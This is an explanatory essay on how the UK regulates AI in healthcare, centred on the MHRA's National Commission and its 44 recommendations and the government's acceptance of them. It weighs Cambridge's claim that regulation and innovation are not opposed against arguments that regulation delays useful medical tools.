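# Regulation and innovation in healthcare AI: the argument around the UK's National Commission

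## The National Commission and the rules it was asked to rethink

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare was an advisory body that worked from September 2025 to September 2026 on how the United Kingdom should regulate artificial intelligence in medicine. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up the Commission and was the main recipient of its advice. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October.

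Medical AI was already in routine use when ministers announced the Commission. According to the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, every stroke unit in England was using software to help doctors read brain scans, and half of hospital trusts were deploying AI to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer. Doctors were also trying out "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, but ministers said regulatory uncertainty was holding these tools back.

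*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a response from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, appeared on the same day as the recommendations. It rejected the idea that a country must choose between regulating AI and innovating with it. Judging that claim takes some knowledge of what the existing rules require of a product and what they allow.

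### When software is a medical device

The MHRA is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care. Its job is to make sure that medicines and devices work and are acceptably safe, and that their benefits justify their risks. It has authority over products and the companies that make them. It does not run hospitals, choose their software or discipline their doctors, so many of the Commission's recommendations are directed to other bodies.

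The UK has no separate statute for medical AI. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also govern wheelchairs and hip implants, cover software with a medical purpose. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* classes AI devices as a subset of this software. A medical purpose means, roughly, diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease or injury. Much hospital software has no such purpose. For example, a program that draws up staff rotas is not a medical device, however sophisticated it is.

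Products of the same type can fall on either side of the boundary of device law. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, from the health technology news site HTN, summarises how the MHRA draws this boundary for ambient voice tools. A tool whose maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review falls outside device law. If the maker sold the same tool as a way of suggesting diagnoses, it would have a medical purpose and the Regulations would apply. A tool outside device law can still harm patients, for example by leaving an allergy out of a summary. The MHRA advises users of these unregulated tools to think carefully about what safe deployment requires, but this advice puts no duty on the maker.

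Nearly everything in this scheme depends on the "intended purpose", the manufacturer's own statement of what the product does, for which patients and who will use it. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) treats a badly defined intended purpose as a potentially serious failure to meet device requirements, because the later work depends on it. For example, a study can test a program intended to flag possible fractures on X-rays of adult wrists. But if the maker specifies only "X-rays", no feasible study could support the claim, and nobody monitoring the program afterwards would know what counted as normal performance. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* similarly advises developers that a statement is probably unsuitable if they cannot generate clinical evidence for its specifics.

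Device law depends on the maker's intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside it if its maker claims no medical use, even when people ask it about their symptoms. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the Commission's third meeting, in December 2025, list the oversight of direct-to-consumer AI, which reaches the public without going through a clinic, among the subjects for discussion.

### Risk classes and the self-declared product

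Once a product counts as a device, its risk class largely determines who checks it. The 2002 Regulations sort general medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk (laboratory tests have their own scheme). For Class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates to examine manufacturers and their evidence. On some routes to market, the certificate can come from a European equivalent instead. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer decides without an approved body that the product meets the requirements, signs a declaration and registers with the MHRA, which records the device without assessing it.

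This is sensible for a bandage. Class I manufacturers still have duties. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of Software* states that every maker of a software device must design, test and monitor the product to the state of the art, and keep documents to support its claim of safety. But no outsider reads those documents before a Class I product reaches patients.

The Commission found that many AI-enabled devices and programs are self-declared Class I products, which leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. It thought some may need more oversight than self-registration before deployment, HTN reports. A product's class depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer writes. A company that says its product informs clinicians but does not itself diagnose may get it into a lower class and avoid an expensive outside assessment. This need not be dishonest,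 because the line between informing a decision and making one is blurred when a busy doctor usually accepts the output.

The records on self-declared products are so thin that it would be hard to tell whether these products have hurt people, and this finding does not establish that they have. The Commission wanted a classification system that deals with the known weaknesses of self-declaration while staying proportionate for products that really are low-risk. It did not ask for all self-declared products to move up a class.

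### Rules written for products that stay the same

Assessing a product before sale assumes that it will not change afterwards, which is true of a hip implant but often not of software. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulation at his agency and others rests on four historic assumptions that AI will change significantly. The first he listed was a long development time.

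One difficulty is that the model may change. *AI as a medical device* (2023), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that some AI models stay fixed once they are on the market, while others retrain in batches or continuously. A small change to the data or the model may have dramatic effects. Device rules require manufacturers to notify and manage "substantial" or "significant" changes, which works when such changes are rare. If a company retrains its model every month and each retraining counts as significant, it faces twelve reviews a year. If none does, the model can become very different from the version that passed assessment without anyone outside the company reviewing it again. Rewriting the intended purpose can also be costly. The NHS warns developers that an approved body, where one is involved, will need to review the new statement and may have to reassess the documentation.

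A model that never changes can also get worse because the hospital around it changes, for example by buying a new scanner or starting to serve an older population. The UK government said at the launch that more factors can affect the performance of an AI system over time and across patient groups than that of pills or hardware. A thorough assessment in one hospital is therefore a limited guide to how well the system will work in another.

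Besides criticising lax rules, the Commission argued that keeping a model safe takes upkeep and timely updates, and that "the current regulatory framework does not enable this best practice easily." A rule that makes every update expensive slows the company down and leaves patients with an older, possibly less accurate version. Developers and patients therefore share an interest in easier updates, which gives some support to the Cambridge view. This applies only to updates that improve the model, so somebody still has to check that they do.

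Regulators have had a partial remedy for several years, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and updates within the agreed scope can then go ahead without a full reassessment. The MHRA published guiding principles for such plans in October 2023 with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada. *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, covers this and similar material under the heading "Principles, not laws (for now)". The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* confirms that the agency supports the plans but that the 2002 Regulations do not yet formally provide for them, so a developer can follow the principles fully and still lack a firm legal basis for its next update.

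Complaints of this kind dominated the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence. According to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the core criticism was that the framework was designed for static devices. Respondents wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

### Who sat on the Commission, and what ministers wanted from it

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an NHS consultant ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, whose job is to promote patients' safety and make sure the health service hears their concerns. Other members listed on the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* page include the head of the Health Foundation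 (a health policy think tank and the Commission's research partner), the legal scholar Richard Susskind, the Cambridge machine-learning professor Neil Lawrence and the chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, an American body. The head of Singapore's regulator was attending by December. Ministers had promised experts from "big tech companies – like Google and Microsoft", but none of the twelve core members they named had a listed post at either company.

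Four working groups supported the core members. Hughes chaired the group on health systems, Lawrence the group on technology, and Cathie Sudlow, of the University of Edinburgh, the group on the devolved authorities. The fourth group covered government. The devolved group mattered because rules designed only for English hospitals would have left gaps. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, and Northern Ireland also follows EU device law.

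The Commission was "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament created it and it had no power to compel anyone. Official documents also call it independent, and its members came largely from outside the MHRA. But the agency chose to create it, hosted it and supplied its secretariat, and the MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the first meeting record that one of the agency's non-executive directors, Paul Goldsmith, attended. This arrangement is common for expert advice to a regulator, but it does mean that the agency under review helped to run the review.

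The Commission had a wide remit. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, a call for evidence opened in December 2025, asked whether the existing framework was sufficient and how it could give fast access to safe and effective devices. It also asked how to check a device's safety once it is in use, and who should be responsible when several parties are involved in deploying it. In the meantime, commissioners were to advise on urgent uncertainties, including those about ambient voice tools.

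Ministers wanted the Commission to tidy the law and also to help deliver commitments in two government plans. The 10 Year Health Plan for England sets out how the NHS should change, and the Life Sciences Sector Plan aims at growth in the industry. Both plans were tied to the ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world. The minutes of the first meeting refer to making Great Britain "the fastest and safest place" to regulate AI and software as a medical device. At the third meeting, commissioners discussed future systems that might match human professionals in many domains, and agreed that regulation should be prepared now so that such systems could go into use quickly and safely.

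Wider adoption was part of the commission's brief, which matters when reading its conclusions, and made it unlikely to recommend a pause. The choice of a patient safety commissioner as deputy chair favoured caution. So does the foreword she and Denniston wrote for the final report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026), in which they call for a system that brings in safe and effective technologies and keeps out those that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready.

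### The recommendations in outline

The report's central conclusion is that regulation should become more proportionate, more system-wide and "lifecycle-based", meaning that oversight continues while a product is in use and changes. The first chapter, on proportionate lifecycle regulation, is about device law. It covers what counts as a device, how to classify it, how to handle updates, how to let products onto the market in stages and how to monitor them afterwards. The second, on system-wide responsibility and safe management, extends duties beyond the manufacturer to hospitals, professionals and regulators. It also covers providers' readiness to use AI and patients' access to redress. The third, on trust, transparency and predictability, covers what patients and staff should know about the AI used around them, and how developers can get an early and reliable answer from regulators.

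Some of the recommendations are more demanding than others. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, reproduces five of them in close to their original wording. Under one, the MHRA would "introduce mechanisms" to identify AI devices in use, including which version is running, and it will be fairly clear in a few years whether the agency has done so. Under another, it would "consider" regulating software by function. Under a third, it would "continue to tailor" its requirements for monitoring after sale, which it could claim to be doing already. A government can accept recommendations like the last two without committing to much.

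### The government's response

The government accepted the Commission's recommendations 26 days after they were published, in the MHRA's 42-page *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The accompanying press release, the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), refers to ten priority areas (corrected from nine later that day) and gives three dates. The MHRA is due to issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI-enabled devices by December 2026. In 2027 it will consult on how to decide which AI products are devices and which class they belong in, the subject of the Commission's first recommendation. A full roadmap, with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations, is due by spring 2027.

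Other promises are less definite. The government will "explore" staged authorisation, which would let hospitals use promising tools early under close supervision, and will work with partners on redress and on patients' role in decisions. The MHRA also opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing products and rules together.

Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that Denniston was "delighted" and took the response as a sign that the government had listened. However, the government's acceptance of the recommendations has not changed the law. Guidance can explain how the MHRA interprets the 2002 Regulations, and may give developers much of the certainty about updates that they lack, but changing the risk classes requires legislation. The consultation that would come before that legislation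 has not yet opened, so a self-declared Class I product still reaches the market as it did before the Commission first met.

The MHRA has since published a strategy running to 2030. A government release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), lists plans for an adaptive framework for AI devices, a new Centre for AI and Digital Health, and greater reliance on the decisions of trusted foreign regulators such as the FDA. The draft guidance on device changes will be the first test of the timetable. On 28 October Healthcare Today still gave December as the deadline, and no draft appears to have been published by 5 December.

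## The Cambridge argument that regulation and innovation are not opposed

ai@cam's response to the Commission is only a few hundred words long. It calls the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it a "false dichotomy". "More often, the opposite holds," ai@cam argues, because without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI, "much of the innovation we hope for cannot happen."

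By writing "more often" and "much of", ai@cam accepts that regulation and innovation sometimes conflict and that some useful tools would reach patients without good institutions. A single rule that stopped a promising product, or a single product that succeeded with little oversight, would therefore not refute the argument. The wording also makes the claim hard to test, because ai@cam does not say how much innovation it means.

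Westmore (2026) was less careful in *Regulation is the trust engine of innovation*, writing that without regulation there can be no trust, and without trust there will be no innovation. Westmore is chief executive of the Health Research Authority, which regulates health research. If "regulation" means device law, his claim is false, because doctors took up AI note-taking tools, which can fall outside it. He could answer that data protection law and doctors' professional rules still applied, but then almost everything in a hospital counts as regulated.

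### The argument step by step

ai@cam does not set out its premises one by one, but its reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. An AI tool improves care only if people use it and it helps when they do.
2. Wide use requires confidence in the tool.
3. Lasting confidence comes from demonstrated safety and benefit, safeguards that people understand, redress when things go wrong, and someone to hold to account. Publicity cannot replace these.
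4. Developers cannot supply all of this alone. It takes competent institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI.
5. So without such institutions, much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen.

The argument is strongest where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that flag fractures on X-rays. Both companies claim excellent accuracy, and nobody at the hospital has the time or skill to check. The hospital may well buy the cheaper program, or neither. The company with the better program then earns nothing from being better and has less reason to keep improving it. If hospitals trust an independent evaluator, that company can prove its claim, so oversight here helps create the market the innovator needs.

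The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Closing the gap* (2022), a report from an expert committee that advised the UK government on new technology, similarly argues that product safety standards can create demand for a new product by giving customers confidence that it is safe. Some doctors also think that weak regulation has held medical AI back. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said the technology had not yet fulfilled its potential because of gaps in the regulatory framework. He gave no examples, but the college's members are among the main users of these tools.

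It is less clear that confidence leads to use. A patient having a stroke does not choose the software that reads the brain scan, and may never learn that the hospital uses it. Managers and doctors choose it, so their confidence matters more directly than the public's. Patients can still stop a tool by withholding their data or complaining loudly enough, but this is slower and less certain.

ai@cam's argument also has a logical gap. ai@cam writes that safeguards, redress and accountability "can" foster confidence, but to conclude that innovation cannot happen without them, it would need to claim that lasting confidence has no other source. People ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms with no promise of redress, so some confidence clearly has other sources. The best reply is that this kind of confidence is fragile and that one widely reported death could end it. This prediction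 is plausible, but ai@cam offers no evidence for it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

ai@cam asks for trustworthy institutions, which are not always the same as trusted ones. An institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and answerable for what it does. It is trusted if people believe in it. A regulator can do excellent work that the public has never heard of, and a company can win people's confidence with good advertising and a poor product.

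The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pressed this distinction in Britain since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argues that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and that they need evidence they can judge to do so. She thinks it is a mistake to aim simply for more trust, because it is foolish to trust people who do not deserve it. Some of the public's wariness about medical AI may therefore be reasonable, and a campaign that removed it could leave patients worse off.

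ai@cam takes a similar line when it writes that confidence will not come from PR campaigns telling people the technology is safe. But its argument needs trust as well as trustworthiness. A trustworthy regulator that nobody believes in may protect patients from bad tools, but it will not persuade a hesitant doctor to use a good one. For trustworthiness to produce trust, people have to be able to see it, which is presumably why ai@cam asks for systems that are demonstrably safe and safeguards that people understand.

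One of the Commission's recommendations would help with this. According to the MHRA, the public should be able to search easily for safety information about a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents. Such a service might reduce trust in some products, which would be a success if those products are bad.

Officials tend to talk about trust itself rather than whether it is deserved. Digital Health's *‘We can’t afford to wait years for AI regulation’ says Tallon* reports a conference in October 2025 at which Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said that losing public trust and confidence was the one thing he could guarantee would slow innovation. He may be right, but a regulator that cared mainly about keeping trust would have a motive to play down failures that one concerned with deserving it would publish. Nothing suggests that Tallon favours concealment, and the Commission's searchable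 safety information would make concealment harder.

### From a safe model to safe use

ai@cam describes "is this model safe?" as a necessary question but not a sufficient one. It wants healthcare institutions to ask as well whether a system is "being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose".

Suppose a company has tested a program that moves urgent chest X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list. One hospital runs it on images from an older scanner that was not in the test data. Another uses it overnight, when the only person looking at the output is a junior doctor with a full waiting room. A third starts treating a low-priority result as a sign that the patient can go home. The program is the same in all three hospitals and may have passed every test that its maker or a regulator set, but the third hospital is now using it to rule out disease, which nobody has tested it for.

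HTN reports that the Commission reached much the same view, pointing to the workflows, people and organisations around a product. In *Between Innovation and Integrity*, Ratnasuriya, a GP and member of the Commission, adds that the people change too, suggesting that clinicians may absorb the software's logic and patients may alter what they disclose. A hospital could therefore use a tool safely in its first month and unsafely in its second year, even if the software stayed the same. ai@cam also worries that a human supervisor may end up nominally responsible for decisions the system has in practice already made.

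If this is right, the MHRA can provide only part of what the argument requires, because it regulates products and cannot monitor every ward. ai@cam accepts this, writing that regulation can set requirements but that practices that develop on wards and in clinics will influence how AI is integrated. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said in the MHRA release that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely.

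This makes the argument more convincing about safety but the remedy more expensive. If every hospital must check every tool against its own staff, equipment and patients, adoption could be slow even if the MHRA approved products in a week. A hospital without people to do the checks would have to wait or skip them. ai@cam treats building these local capabilities as the next phase of policy, but it does not discuss who would pay for them.

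### What "false dichotomy" can mean

People who call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one may mean that the two can coexist, that regulation never prevents any innovation, or that each needs the other.

The claim that regulation and innovation can coexist is the easiest to defend. Medicines are among the most heavily regulated products in the world, and companies keep inventing new ones. ai@cam clearly believes at least this much, since it ends by hoping for regulation and innovation "working together". But the claim is modest, because a country could have both and still have less innovation than it would with better rules.

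ai@cam does not claim that regulation is free of cost, and nothing in its argument could show that it is. The Commission's own research points the other way. A report on its public engagement from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found wide support for the idea that regulation can enable innovation. It also noted evidence that over-regulation can slow access to useful technology and put undue burdens on developers and healthcare providers. Even Westmore, who denies that regulation is a barrier, accepts that it can be done badly.

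On whether regulation and innovation need each other, ai@cam argues mainly that innovation needs institutions. Denniston, the Commission's chair, gives a good reason to think that regulators also need innovation. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, Denniston wrote in November 2025 that a failure to innovate can be as much of a risk to patient safety as a failure to regulate. If the purpose of regulation is to keep patients safe, a regulator that keeps out a tool able to catch missed cancers is failing at that purpose. But this warning also implies that regulation can get in the way of innovation.

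Other statements by the Commission's leaders vary in strength. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), Denniston and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, wrote that the challenge is "not choosing between innovation and safety" but achieving both, which presents coexistence as a goal. Hughes again described coexistence in MedRegs' *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026), a post on the MHRA's blog, writing that regulation protects patients "while allowing innovation to grow". Tallon made a stronger claim when the Commission reported, saying that the opportunities of AI will come "only" with a modern regulatory framework. A year earlier, he had told the October conference that regulation "could become an enabler" if it was responsive and responsible, and that the country did not need over-regulation.

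Denniston's most memorable version of the argument appears in Digital Health's *Alastair Denniston* (2026), an interview from February: "The better your brakes, the faster you can go." The comparison supports only some kinds of regulation. Good brakes let a driver go faster because the driver can rely on them when something goes wrong, but a brake that is always half on just slows the car. The comparison works well for what Denniston was discussing, which was detecting problems after launch and intervening before anyone comes to harm. It does not support a long review before launch, which would need a separate defence.

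### Why a necessary regulator can still write a bad rule

ai@cam begins with *regulation* and then argues for *institutions*. These are easy to run together. Almost everyone agrees that Britain needs a body to license drivers, but it does not follow that learners should wait a year for a test. In the same way, the NHS may need a competent device regulator and still be worse off if that regulator demands a full reassessment every time a company retrains its model. To defend that demand, somebody would have to show how much harm it prevents, how much benefit it delays, and why a cheaper check would not do.

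The Regulatory Horizons Council gives examples of regulation both helping and hindering new technology. European standards for 2G mobile phones created opportunities that Nokia and Ericsson seized, and tighter emissions limits pushed carmakers to develop new engines. But the European Union's approval process for genetically modified organisms, and the uncertainty around it, led some companies, including BASF, to abandon products they were developing, even though the EU never banned the technology. The Council also describes how makers of compact fluorescent bulbs influenced the ban on incandescent ones, which hindered makers of LEDs and delayed the better technology.

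These are brief sketches, and the Council admits in one case that it is hard to prove what would have happened under different rules. But they suggest that the amount of regulation is a poor guide to its effect. Developers of fusion energy, for example, were held back because they didn't know what the rules would be, and more regulation might have helped them if it had been early and clear. The same may be true of an AI company that cannot tell whether its next update will need a new certificate.

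The Council's method for judging a proposed rule covers much of what the Cambridge argument leaves out. Under this method, a regulator should ask how large the potential harm is, whether it can be reversed or compensated, and how soon and through what chain of events it might come. The regulator should also ask who would suffer and whether they could protect themselves. It should weigh the benefits the rule might prevent, and consider monitoring the situation without intervening as a real option.

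If a hospital program wrongly reports to a doctor that a scan shows no cancer, the harm may be permanent and the patient cannot spot the mistake, so a costly check is easier to justify. If another program drafts a clumsy appointment letter that a receptionist reads before sending, the harm is small and easy to put right. A trustworthy regulator should treat the two tools differently, but it needs more than trustworthiness to decide how.

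### Who is making the argument

ai@cam published its reflections without naming an author. Its leader is Neil Lawrence, the commissioner who chaired the Technology Working Group. When ai@cam praises the Commission for moving beyond an "old-fashioned framing" of policy, it is therefore partly praising its own leader's work, a connection the piece does not mention. This does not show that Lawrence wrote it, although in the MHRA release that day he too argued that approving a product once is not enough.

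Lawrence also has ties to the technology industry. According to his ai@cam biography, he is the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a chair named after Google's AI laboratory, and spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon. The MHRA lists him as chief scientist of the company Trent AI. The group he chaired included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Anthropic, Palantir and several medical AI companies. Commissioners and working group members were unpaid.

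It is hard to say which way such ties would influence ai@cam. A technology company might want light rules, or demanding ones that smaller rivals cannot afford. The ties are no reason to reject the argument, which should be judged on its premises. But they do mean that ai@cam's support for the Commission's conclusions is not that of an outside observer.

The same goes for the agreement among Denniston, Hughes and Tallon. They worked on the same project, and Tallon chaired the Commission's working group on government, so their statements are better read as one shared position than as independent judgements. Regulators also have an obvious stake in the idea that regulation helps innovation.

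### Bradford's version of the argument

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, made a longer and more independent case two years earlier, about digital technology in general. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) disputes the common view that strict digital rules are the reason the European Union has very few large technology companies. The EU's rules are the strictest of the big Western economies, and European firms account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American firms.

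Bradford thinks obstacles other than regulation explain why Europe lags behind the United States in technology. A European start-up has to expand across many national markets with different languages and laws. It finds it harder to raise large sums, its founders face harsher bankruptcy laws if they fail, and immigration policy makes it harder to hire foreign talent. A later summary by Bradford adds inflexible labour markets. The United States does better on all of these, and she argues that it could regulate technology more strictly without losing these advantages.

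Bradford also points out that Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe regulated the digital economy quite lightly, yet no comparable European companies appeared. This is probably her best evidence, but it is not decisive. The EU had a data protection directive from 1995, and she cites scholars such as Tal Zarsky who believe that Europe's older privacy law did hold companies back. The directive was weaker than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that replaced it, as Bradford replies, but it could still have been strict enough to hold companies back.

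Bradford acknowledges that complying with regulation costs companies money and that the burden is relatively heavier for small firms. She reports an estimate that America's 500 largest companies had spent about $7.8 billion on complying with the GDPR by May 2018. She also cites a 2022 study that found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and concluded that the law led to a substantial loss of innovation. Bradford notes that some of the lost apps may have been copies of others. She concludes that privacy law limits some kinds of innovation and encourages others, such as the iPhone feature that asks users whether an app may track them.

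Bradford makes a good case that strict regulation and a strong technology industry can coexist, and she acknowledges that regulation has costs. Her abstract makes a stronger claim, describing the article as "severing" technology regulation from its alleged harm to innovation. The evidence does not support that claim, because regulation could explain some of the gap between Europe and America even if capital markets and bankruptcy law explain most of it.

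The article has drawn few direct replies. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work they like, published a review that presents Bradford as rejecting the intuitive explanation for Europe's lag. The newsletter Silicon Continent argues that growing evidence shows the GDPR doing more harm than good to European technology, and cites the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. It disputes Bradford's earlier work on the global reach of EU rules and does not address this article. The two positions are not entirely opposed, because the GDPR could be bad for European technology companies on balance without being the main reason that Europe has no Google.

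Bradford's argument applies only partly to medicine. She writes mostly about privacy and competition law, which generally let a company launch a product first and answer for it afterwards. The maker of a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate before selling it, so a slow process can use up the company's money before it has any customers. The FDA also reviews many devices before they go on sale, so the United States is not a lightly regulated contrast in this field. Bradford thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the effects of AI regulation.

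Her advice to look for other causes before blaming the rules is still useful. If a diagnostic tool never reaches British patients, the reason may be the MHRA's requirements, or that no hospital had the money and staff to introduce it.

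## The objection that regulation delays useful medical AI

Some critics think that regulators keep good medical tools from patients and have a built-in incentive to do so. Economists developed this argument about medicines decades before anyone had to regulate medical AI.

Newspapers and politicians can identify the victims of a harmful drug and blame the regulator that approved it. But when a regulator spends three years reviewing a good drug, most of the people who die in the meantime never learn that it could have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study, even when the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay from the website FDAReview.org, extends this argument to conclude that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". It compares drug approvals before and after Congress tightened the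 law in 1962, drugs in America with drugs elsewhere, and approved uses with the "off-label" uses that doctors prescribe without FDA approval.

### Peltzman and the 1962 drug amendments

The first of those comparisons goes back to a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the 1962 amendments also made them prove that it worked. Peltzman counted about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

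Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he also concluded that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs less common. He put their net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Drug discovery might have slowed even without the 1962 law, so other economists tried to isolate the law's effect by using Britain, where it did not apply, as a control. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, concluded that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of developing drugs. They also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

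Policymakers did not welcome Peltzman's study in the 1970s, but Mulligan (2022) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that it influenced two recent American decisions. After the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimates that this discouraged some innovation but that consumers gained more than they lost. He also credits the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine case is better evidence for faster regulation than for less regulation, because manufacturers still had to test their vaccines on tens of thousands of people first.

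The best-known case on the other side is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The United States largely escaped because the FDA had held up approval, and the scandal led Congress to pass the 1962 amendments. But the FDA had held the drug up under the older law. A follower of Peltzman can therefore support safety review and still think that requiring proof of effectiveness does more harm than good.

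That position is harder to defend for diagnostic AI. Unlike a useless pill, which may be harmless, a useless diagnostic program leads doctors to believe that ill people are well. Proving that such a program is safe therefore consists mostly of proving that it works, so Peltzman's finding about the 1962 rule is weak evidence for relaxing checks on its accuracy.

### Why delay may cost more with AI

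Other parts of the delay argument, such as the burden on small firms, apply more strongly to AI than to drugs. Suppose the evidence and outside assessment for a product cost £200,000. A company that sells to 100 hospitals can recover this at £2,000 per hospital, but a start-up with four customers needs £50,000 from each. Kev Coleman of the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank that favours market-based health policy, told the medical equipment magazine 24x7 that policymakers should avoid rules that benefit the biggest AI vendors while keeping out start-ups.

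An AI model may be out of date after several years of review, while a drug would still be the same drug. Slow compliance can also push clinicians and patients towards unregulated alternatives, according to the technology trade association techUK (2026), which calls this "shadow AI". An example is a doctor under pressure who pastes a patient's history into a general-purpose chatbot. Mulligan argues similarly that, for medicines, a full account of the harm from delay must include the unsafe or ineffective treatments that people use while they wait. If people often turn to unregulated AI in this way, a strict rule may leave patients with a worse tool and no oversight. Neither techUK nor Mulligan measures how often this happens with medical AI.

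### Where one update loses time

A hypothetical small company makes a program that flags possible fractures on X-rays and needs an approved body's certificate. Several hospitals buy a new scanner, and the program starts to miss fractures on the scanner's images. The company's engineers retrain the model in three weeks.

The company must now decide whether the change is "significant". ABHI, the trade association for British health technology companies, says in its response to the Commission's call for evidence that UK guidance is not specific enough about this (ABHI, 2026). Manufacturers cannot predict what they must document, what they must tell the regulator, or what will need a new assessment. So the company pays a consultant for an opinion.

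It then tests the new model on images from both old and new scanners, in case the repair has introduced another fault. A careful company would do this whatever the law required. If the change is significant, the approved body has to review it, unless it was covered by a change plan agreed in advance. UK law does not yet formally provide for such plans.

After that, each hospital may repeat its own safety, security and data protection checks, often using the same documents. techUK attributes much of this duplication to worries about liability and the lack of a mechanism for hospitals to rely on a central endorsement. Meanwhile, the hospitals either switch the program off or keep using the version that misses fractures.

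If these steps take six months and the company improves its model every three months, the newest version a hospital can install is already two versions old. The testing protects patients, and the outside review may too, since companies are not the best judges of their own work. But the initial uncertainty and the repeated paperwork protect almost nobody, and the government could remove both without making the product less safe.

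### What industry and clinicians want

Industry respondents were the most likely to find the current rules too tight. In the MHRA's summary of the call for evidence, 65% of them rated the framework somewhat or too restrictive. Hospitals and other healthcare providers were divided, with 48% calling it restrictive and 38% loose. One healthcare professional complained that the route into the NHS "creates unnecessary friction for safe, evidence-based innovation", but 52% of healthcare professionals thought the rules too loose and 37% too restrictive. Among patients and the public, 77% thought them too loose. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in each group as a whole.

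Most industry respondents also said the framework's safety and performance standards were insufficient. These complaints are compatible, because a company can reasonably find the rules both slow and vague.

In its response, ABHI considers existing device law sufficient for now and opposes an immediate legislative upheaval. It wants a manual with worked examples of which products count as devices, and a single set of evidence that every NHS body would accept. It also wants stronger enforcement, especially against self-declared Class I products, because companies that skimp on compliance can undercut those that do not. This would mean more regulation for some competitors of ABHI's members, which would suit the members but also protect patients.

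techUK asks for a fast track for low-risk tools and a fuller route for high-risk ones, with more weight on monitoring after launch. In June, techUK pointed out that six of the ten key findings from the call for evidence matched its own positions. The findings summarised what respondents had written, techUK included, so the match tells us that its views are widely shared and little about whether they are right.

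*A good regulation guide*, by the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, covers the whole economy. It reports that compliance costs some businesses up to £50 million a year and argues that Britain has forgotten that regulation is not meant to remove every risk. But it also says that "Mass deregulation is not the answer". Its figures come from a survey of just over 30 of the most heavily regulated firms, which are not typical.

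In *AI won't wait for regulators*, Zaid Al-Fagih, a former NHS doctor who runs Rhazes AI, argues for trusting doctors to govern AI themselves. He worries that badly designed rules will penalise companies that try to comply while leaving generic AI apps alone. He has a commercial interest in the outcome, but ABHI also worries about tools that compete for NHS contracts without the same oversight.

### The case for much less regulation

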